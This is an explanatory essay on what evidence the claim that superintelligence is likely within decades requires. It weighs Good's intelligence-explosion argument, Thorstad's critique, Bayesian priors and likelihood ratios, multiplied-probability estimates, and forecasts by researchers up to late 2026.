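# Evidence standards for the claim that superintelligence is likely within decades

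## What is being claimed, and how evidence bears on it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but many AI researchers and forecasters think somebody probably will within the next few decades. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known ones brought their estimates forward to within a few years. Others think the evidence falls far short of supporting such forecasts. The two sides disagree partly about facts concerning AI but also, to a surprising extent, about how much evidence such a large claim needs and who has to supply it.

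### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

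Good's argument has two gaps. First, it starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone. On how to get that far, Good offered only the remark that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, it seemed "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Second, each machine can design a better one, as Good said, without causing an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion needs gains that hold up or come faster and faster. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no argument that the gains would do either.

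Good acknowledged that he was speculating. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects such forecasts, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

Later writers tried to give the predicted dates a firmer basis. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) starts with the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was bound to come. By 1993 Vinge had proposed three mechanisms for it: accelerating technical progress, an intelligence explosion, and people's desire to get there before their rivals. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the mid-2040s by extrapolating from the exponential growth of computer hardware to technology in general.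 He argued that each technology levels off but its successor improves faster. Both men thought the outcome inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it only likely, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls of AI researchers, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil had relied on growth curves. To dispute the polls, critics have to argue that the respondents don't know the answer, rather than that growth will flatten.

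### What the words cover

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is still the usual one. It covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. This excludes a program that is superhuman only at chess, but it doesn't specify how far a mind must exceed human performance to qualify.

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. For example, if tens of thousands of experts worked for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, a superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or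 less. (The 2010 cut-off stops the experts from building a superintelligence of their own.) A system that only equals human experts across the board falls between the two definitions.

Others define these terms differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They note that the choice of definition can make a large difference to forecasts. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

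In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can see plainly from below where the cloud is, but once the mist thickens around them, they can argue for an hour about whether they are inside it. So people can disagree in good faith about whether AGI is already here, and the answer would tell them little about when superintelligence will come.

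### Four claims in one

"Superintelligence is likely within decades" bundles together at least four claims:

1. AI will match human experts across cognitive work.
2. AI will take over the work of AI research.
3. Automated AI research will carry AI on to superintelligence.
4. All this will happen by a given date, with a given probability.

Whether AI matches experts is the easiest of these claims to test, because researchers can give both the same work and compare the results. But a result in one field may not carry over to another. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is about as strong as evidence gets for the ability to prove theorems. Patel also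 quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Mathematics also differs from most expert work in that a computer can check the answer.

A few companies hold much of the relevant evidence about the automation of AI research, in records of how much of the work AI does and whether research has sped up as a result. Patel also argues that AI companies want recipes that make models better and don't much mind whether anyone understands why the recipes work. Persistently trying a great many ideas, which Patel thinks current systems do superbly, should therefore work even better in AI research than in mathematics. So Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers first and experts in every other field afterwards. Anyone who accepts that order will see AI's poor performance at, say, running a business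 as only weak evidence against superintelligence within decades.

The step from automated research to superintelligence is the same gap as in Good's argument. It depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Genewein and colleagues describe these as two competing growth rates, and warn that the difference between them is hard to measure in the early phase, when people most want to know it. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is the main point of dispute. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil describes the "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data more efficiently to make still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. A person could expect AI research to be fully automatic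 by next summer and still doubt that this loop would run so far. Direct evidence is scarce, since nobody has yet watched a fully automated research programme run for any length of time.

Genewein and colleagues list three routes to superintelligence besides this feedback loop: making AGI systems larger, finding a new technical approach, and combining very many AI agents into a collective. A good argument against the feedback loop is therefore strong evidence against superintelligence within three years, but weaker evidence against it within thirty.

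A forecast that gives a date and a probability has to account for everything that could affect the outcome, including what people decide to do. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes his forecast conditional on developers not slowing down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A route that requires several uncertain steps is also less probable than each step alone. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI matches experts by 2045, an 80% chance that it then automates AI research by the same date, and a 70% chance that superintelligence follows in time. Each number is high, but the probability of that whole route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Critics can misuse this arithmetic by splitting the route into a dozen steps and treating them as independent, which they aren't. If AI does come to match experts in every field, automated AI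 research becomes much more probable than it looked beforehand, and the later numbers have to reflect that.

### Possible, not ruled out, likely

Much of the confusion comes from words about probability. "Possible" means that no law of nature forbids superintelligence. "Cannot be ruled out" means that its probability, given the evidence, is not close to zero, so it could be 3% or 90%. "Likely" usually means more probable than not. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind write that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI progress will continue to accelerate, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will.

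In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the sceptical philosopher David Thorstad (2024) insists that explosive growth in machine intelligence does not become credible just because it is shown to be physically possible or because the evidence fails to exclude it. People who expect superintelligence soon also have reason to distinguish what is possible from what is credible. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, and thinks anyone who gives that no real weight is making a clear mistake. But he also worries that some people have begun to treat it as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

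Dates cause similar trouble. Forethought's essay includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most probable single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and his median was 2030, because the forecast had a long tail of later years. He could therefore accurately say both that 2028 was the most likely year and that it probably wouldn't happen by 2028. Ord suspects that some arguments over timelines come from people describing different parts of much the same distribution.

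### Priors and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule gives the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. It needs two inputs. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

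Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 is strong, but where it leaves someone depends on where they started. Someone who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, and 20 out of 119 is about 17%. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or about 69%. They agree on the strength of the evidence and have both done the sum correctly, yet only the second now thinks the claim likely. To reach even odds, the first person needed a ratio of 99, while the second needed only 9.

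Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about the prior, the probability assigned before weighing the evidence, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. Thorstad calls the growth that an intelligence explosion requires "extraordinary", by which he means that it has a low prior. Someone who sees superintelligence as the continuation of a decades-long trend will have a much higher prior. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Different priors would produce that pattern, but so would different judgements about what the data show.

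More evidence can narrow the gap. A second piece with a ratio of 20 would take the two people to about 80% and 98%, but only if it is independent of the first. Mowshowitz reports that many people revised their forecasts in November 2026 in response to a single report by the evaluation organisation METR on the pace of research at Anthropic. Those revisions are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all rest on the same report.

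The same evidence can also have different likelihood ratios for different claims. A machine's solution to a famous mathematical problem is strong evidence that AI is approaching expert level, because the solution is far more probable if that is true than if it isn't. But the solution is nearly as probable if automated AI research later stalls as if it leads to superintelligence. The likelihood ratio for the claim that automated research leads to superintelligence is therefore much closer to 1, the value at which evidence doesn't change a claim's probability.

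Good was an early advocate of this way of reasoning, and complained that very few statisticians accepted it in 1950. According to Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a probability slightly above zero, because no evidence can change a prior of zero. Evidence cannot change a prior of 100% either, which is the problem with calling the singularity inevitable.

### Individual forecasts

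Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The table shows this forecast alongside those that three other people gave in November 2026.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast | Source |
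|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | The Decoder |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027; no probability given | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers do not slow down | Patel |
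| Ege Erdil | A software feedback loop that runs through many orders of magnitude | 10–20% within three years | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

Legg's 50% is the highest probability in the table for any date this decade, but it is for minimal AGI, the least demanding milestone. On Legg's scale, as The Decoder describes it, "full AGI" comes three to six years later and covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond that. A headline that puts Legg's 50% next to Christiano's one in three makes Legg look like the bolder forecaster, though Christiano's forecast is for a far more powerful system. In 2026, Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities,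 which also falls short of superintelligence.

Patel uses the word "superintelligence" in the essay's subtitle for AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, which falls short of the DeepMind researchers' definition. The forecast is also hard to score because Patel doesn't attach a probability to it. If 2030 passes and the forecast hasn't come true, nobody can say how wrong Patel was.

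Erdil and Kokotajlo come closest to forecasting the same thing. In their conversation with Patel, Erdil says the evidence is not enough for high confidence in the software loop and gives it a 10–20% chance over three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Erdil's odds are between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so one new piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio between 4 and 9, depending on where he starts, would bring him to 50%.

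## The view that the claim is extraordinary and its advocates must prove it

Electricity and the internet each took decades to change how people live. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon think it will change life far more and much faster than either did. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls the natural first response "default scepticism", the view that very strange things rarely happen, so someone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence.

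A rough calculation shows how heavy that burden could be. Suppose only two earlier changes were on this scale, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, and both fell within the last 10,000 years or so. Then a random 25-year period has about a 0.5% chance of containing the start of another, and the evidence for superintelligence within 25 years would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach even odds. The calculation is weak because it measures how rare such changes are per year. They look much less rare per researcher, because research on today's scale is so new, and a prior based on the number of researchers would give the next 25 years far more than 0.5%. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejects the heavy burden partly because he thinks the present is already a very unusual time.

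In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different default view of AI. They class it with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their huge effects, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. Someone who starts from this view can expect AI to transform the economy and still want a great deal of evidence before forecasting superintelligence.

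### The hypothesis Thorstad attacks

Thorstad argues in detail that advocates bear a heavy burden of proof, but the claim he targets is narrower than superintelligence within decades. He defines the "singularity hypothesis" as the claim that AI systems will become able to raise their own general intelligence, that this intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that machines will end up so far ahead that humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with them. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that advocates expect afterwards.

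Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the hypothesis, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other advocates expect 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Exponential growth can be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Most advocates therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth goes to infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

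Growth of this kind tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad argues that advocates must show not only that growth is fast today, but also that it will stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude.

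### Why growth might slow

The low prior is one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. The other four are reasons to expect the growth to slow down.

Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change this pattern, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

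Bottlenecks also limit how much AI research can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. AI research needs chips, factories, minerals and power stations, and it's hard to see supplies of all of these growing thousands of times faster at once. This is a good argument against Bostrom's 18 months to infinity, but a weaker one against superintelligence, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a year.

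The argument from physical limits is similar. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Nobody doubts that limits exist, but the advocates' claim requires only that they lie well above the human level. Fisher and Severini, citing Bostrom, mention that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons, which is one reason to think the limits are that high.

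Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

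*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, points out that the chess and Go results depend heavily on the choice of scale. Researchers usually score players in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains points steadily is therefore making linear progress in Elo but exponential progress in its odds of winning. This ambiguity doesn't support the singularity hypothesis, because its advocates still have to say which scale measures the ability to build better AI.

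### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the process continues. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the gap in their design abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

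Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single data point from the very start of computing, when easy ideas were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Moreover, Turing's machines didn't go on to design better ones, so the example doesn't contain even one full cycle of the loop it is meant to support.

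Bostrom's argument is more elaborate. It starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit. An intelligence explosion needs high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for a long time.

Thorstad considers Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Programmers might simulate a human brain, then quickly tidy up and copy the simulation. They might feed a system far more data, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but denies that it would go very far. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single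 leap, or that systems might reach a level of general reasoning at which they can rapidly improve themselves. Thorstad replies that these suggestions do little more than restate the hypothesis, and that Bostrom gives no evidence for them. This seems right, because describing an AI that rapidly improves itself gives someone who doubts the possibility no reason to believe it.

Bostrom's remaining argument is historical. He supposes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to capacity. Once the AI itself supplies the design effort, that effort rises with its intelligence, *I*. The growth rate, which is effort divided by recalcitrance, is then *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*², and growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant. A doubling took about eighteen times as much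 research at the end of the period as at the beginning, so recalcitrance was rising.

Thorstad confuses two units in this answer. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, while the eighteenfold figure is the rise in effort per doubling, and later doublings added many more transistors. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Eighteen times the effort therefore added transistors three million times as fast, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With that correction, Bostrom's *I*² becomes roughly *I*^1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

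Thorstad's other point, that intelligence doesn't rise in step with transistors, does defeat Bostrom's argument. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance really did rise eighteenfold, and no explosion follows. So the disagreement depends on which scale is used to measure intelligence, and there is no agreed scale.

### Replies to Thorstad

In reply to a summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that growth can speed up even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty does.

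*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models research done by AI on a fixed stock of chips. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as much AI labour. Some of that labour duplicates other work, so research output rises by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the relative growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up whenever λ is bigger than β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, output rises by 68%, difficulty rises by 41%, and growth is about 19% faster. With β at 1, growth is about 16% slower. Both cases have diminishing returns, so we would need to measure λ and β to know whether growth will speed up.

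The same paper also gives Thorstad some support. Training a new model and making a new chip both take time, which limits how many rounds of improvement can happen before a given date, however large the gain from each. The limit would not hold if the time per round shrank rapidly towards zero, but the paper treats that as highly unlikely. Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date is therefore harder to achieve than most models imply. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching that point, so this argument counts against hyperbolic growth specifically.

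Another reply is that accelerating growth isn't extraordinary. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. On that pattern, if one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would take only 2,000 years in total. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model with this pattern of acceleration to estimates of world output over thousands of years. A commenter under *Summary* calls the pattern one of the more robust in world history and doesn't think it extraordinary to expect it to roughly continue. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't by itself imply a singularity in intelligence, but thinks a very large rise in intelligence would be an unsurprising part of such growth.

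How much this should change the prior depends on how one reads the historical record. Output in recent decades has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts, and attempts to count the value of free goods such as email don't close the gap. Some critics also think growth sped up in a few jumps, not continuously as in Roodman's model. Thorstad's example of population growth draws on the same evidence, since the 1960 forecast of infinite population extended the pattern Kremer described, which had held for an extremely long time and then broke. Sustained acceleration has therefore happened before, which makes it less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests, but it ended because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Advocates can fairly say that this limit doesn't apply to software, although software does need chips and electricity.

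Some of Thorstad's critics ask why the growth has to be *sustained*. One argues that a few days of explosive growth would be a singularity, whatever happened next, if it left humans no longer the most intelligent agents on Earth. A reply in the same discussion is that growth which soon fades would resemble the population boom of 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The two sides disagree about what counts as a break, and the critic's version is closer to superintelligence as most people define it, since no standard definition requires a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

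*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophers' criticisms and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety. This weaker claim needs much less evidence, but it also supports less of the advocates' case. Thorstad notes that slower growth leaves time for rival projects to compete and for society to react, which makes it harder to argue that a single system would end up in control.

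### Whose expertise counts

Fisher and Severini also want a heavy burden of proof, but for a different reason. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will soon remake society, and "sceptics", who don't. They argue that the two camps differ less over the technology than over three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence is possible outside biology, and whether anyone would recognise it; how far ahead people can sensibly forecast technology; and whether innovations will keep outpacing the obstacles to further innovation.

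On the last question, they sketch three possible worlds. In the first, obstacles grow faster than innovations and progress stagnates. In the second, the two keep pace. In the third, innovations outpace obstacles and make further innovations easier, as an intelligence explosion requires. The evidence they cite weighs against an explosion. By one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years. They think anyone who believes AGI is near has to defend favourable answers to all three questions, and has to be certain of those answers to call AGI inevitable.

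If Fisher and Severini are right, knowing how to build neural networks gives a person little authority on whether superintelligence is likely within decades. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to take seriously the warnings of the scientists who had designed AI. Fisher and Severini want governments to listen to political theorists and to philosophers of history, science and technology as well. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton, probably the best-known of those scientists, attributes the difference between AI's optimists and its pessimists to temperament. They also have a practical reason for keeping the burden of proof high. If enough governments and companies come to think AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which will help to bring it about.

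Their argument weakens one kind of support for the claim that superintelligence is likely but provides no evidence against it. Sceptics' forecasts can also fail. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, thinks technologies follow S-curves that level off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use in the United States would settle at about 72%, but it has reached about 92%.

Advocates may also have less to prove than Fisher and Severini think. Definitions of superintelligence refer to performance, so advocates can leave open whether a machine "really" understands anything. A forecast about AI also doesn't require all of technology to keep growing exponentially. And engineers can now measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which is one of the main questions, though so far they have done this mostly inside the companies.

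### Multiplying the conditions

Another way to reach a low probability is to list everything that has to go right. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They asked whether "transformative AGI" would arrive by 2043, by which they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

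| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
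| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a small product. They defend the method by arguing that their conditions are general enough to cover the different routes to AGI, and that they adjusted each estimate to assume the other conditions are met. For instance, they expect a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and to run a higher risk of war.

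Adjustments like these are hard to make by instinct. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole project has an 11% chance. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 98% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 62% chance, and nobody knows which. Each step on its own still has an 80% chance, but the whole project now has a 41% chance. After nine steps have succeeded, the problem is almost certainly easy and the tenth step has a 97% chance, so a forecaster who only raises the estimate from 80% to 85% is still far too low.

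One reader of the essay replied at length that success on one condition can make up for failure on another. For example, if algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than the brain, AI needs fewer chips and costs less to run. The reader compares the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by multiplying together five chances of 1 in 2, which gives 1 in 32. The right answer is 1 in 2, because high values offset low ones. The reader also disputes the 16% for running costs, the lowest number in the table. That figure depends on an estimate that a computer needs between one and ten million operations to match one firing of a synapse. By that standard, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, should have performed like a brain with about 1,000 neurons.

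The 0.4% figure is not an estimate for superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their bar is much higher than superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. A superintelligence could exist without cheap robots, without costing less than $25 an hour and perhaps without a massive increase in chip production. Without those three conditions, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to about 9%. The estimates would need rethinking for superintelligence, but most of the gap between 0.4% and 9% comes from conditions that superintelligence doesn't have to meet.

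### What has changed by the end of 2026

In 2024, Thorstad invited advocates to produce a measure on which AI's abilities grow exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. METR now has a well-known candidate, which tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models complete in half of their attempts. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. According to Williams, it has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. The growth rate has therefore risen, as the singularity hypothesis requires.

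The measure meets Thorstad's request but doesn't settle the underlying argument. Doubling every three and a half months, the figure grows a thousandfold in about three years, but few people would call today's models a thousand times as intelligent as those of 2023. Advocates still have to show how the ability to complete longer tasks relates to the ability to design better AI.

Evidence on that connection has started to appear. Williams cites METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. If this is right, AI labour at one company has more than made up for easy ideas running out for about a year. That is too short a time to show what happens over many cycles of self-improvement, which was Thorstad's worry.

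Fisher and Severini take an objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Where there is no good information about what outcome to aim for, AI has to learn from what people do, and Acemoglu argues that it then won't do better than people. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof rules out any general claim that systems trained on human work can't get beyond it. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics has the kind of information that Acemoglu says is missing elsewhere. His objection still stands for fields such as management, where good results are hard to measure. Proofs also need no new factories or power stations, so this one doesn't affect the arguments about bottlenecks and physical limits.

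Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is conclusive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that their opponents may be right, and Williams thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments also accept that AI will keep improving and dispute only how fast and how far, so they are much stronger against forecasts of superintelligence within a few years than against forecasts of it within decades. For example, if someone expects superintelligence in four years and progress is five times slower than they expect, it still arrives in twenty.

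## The view that the claim meets an ordinary standard

Some advocates accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but deny that theirs is extraordinary. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) makes the best-known case for this. Karnofsky first thought such forecasts were too wild to accept without very good arguments, but he rejected that reaction after trying to work out what could justify it.

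The essay is about "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky mainly has in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Such systems need not be superintelligent, though they could presumably help build systems that are. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

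Karnofsky suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, millions of start-ups exist and almost none of them become Google, so a founder who says theirs will be the next Google starts with a low prior and needs evidence to overcome it. Karnofsky therefore looks for simple views that count against transformative AI and asks how low a prior each one gives.

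### The most important century

Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI could soon put the world on course for a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. Only one century can be the most important, and humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

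Karnofsky replies that centuries are not alike. For most of the human past, populations were tiny and technology barely built on itself, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. If there is a 10% chance that people launch a galactic civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. He admits that this is still far below his own figure. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 180, but starting from 1 in 10 million would take a ratio of nearly 2 million. He points to other signs that the present is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but he doesn't quantify them.

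Most of this burden falls on the claim that this century is the most important one, which forecasters of superintelligence don't have to make. Karnofsky starts with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. He then gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least another 50% that whatever replaces them can build a lasting galactic civilisation. Multiplying these gives about 17%. Superintelligence could arrive in 2045 without either of the later steps following, and a later century could still matter more.

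Karnofsky also distrusts this kind of scepticism in general. Somebody presumably has to live in the most important century, and he is suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably convince those people that they don't. That is a good objection to people who won't consider the evidence at all, but a weaker one to a low prior, which people living in that century could overcome by looking at what was happening around them.

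### Treating each year as a trial

Tom Davidson, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a prior for AGI directly. By AGI he means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into the research and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asks what probability this person, in 2021, should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

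The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a simple answer when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. By his rule, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a trial at building AGI, there have been 64 failures, so the chance of another in the following year is 65/66. For the year after that it is 66/67, and so on. Multiplying the sixteen fractions through 2036 cancels everything except 65/81, which gives about an 80% chance that AGI is not built by then and about a 20% chance that it is.

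Davidson rejects this answer because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within a decade, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. He keeps the general approach, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes as a sequence of trials, but chooses a lower first-year chance. If that chance is 1 in *X*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in (*X* + *n*). The same cancelling gives:

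chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 ÷ (*X* + 79)

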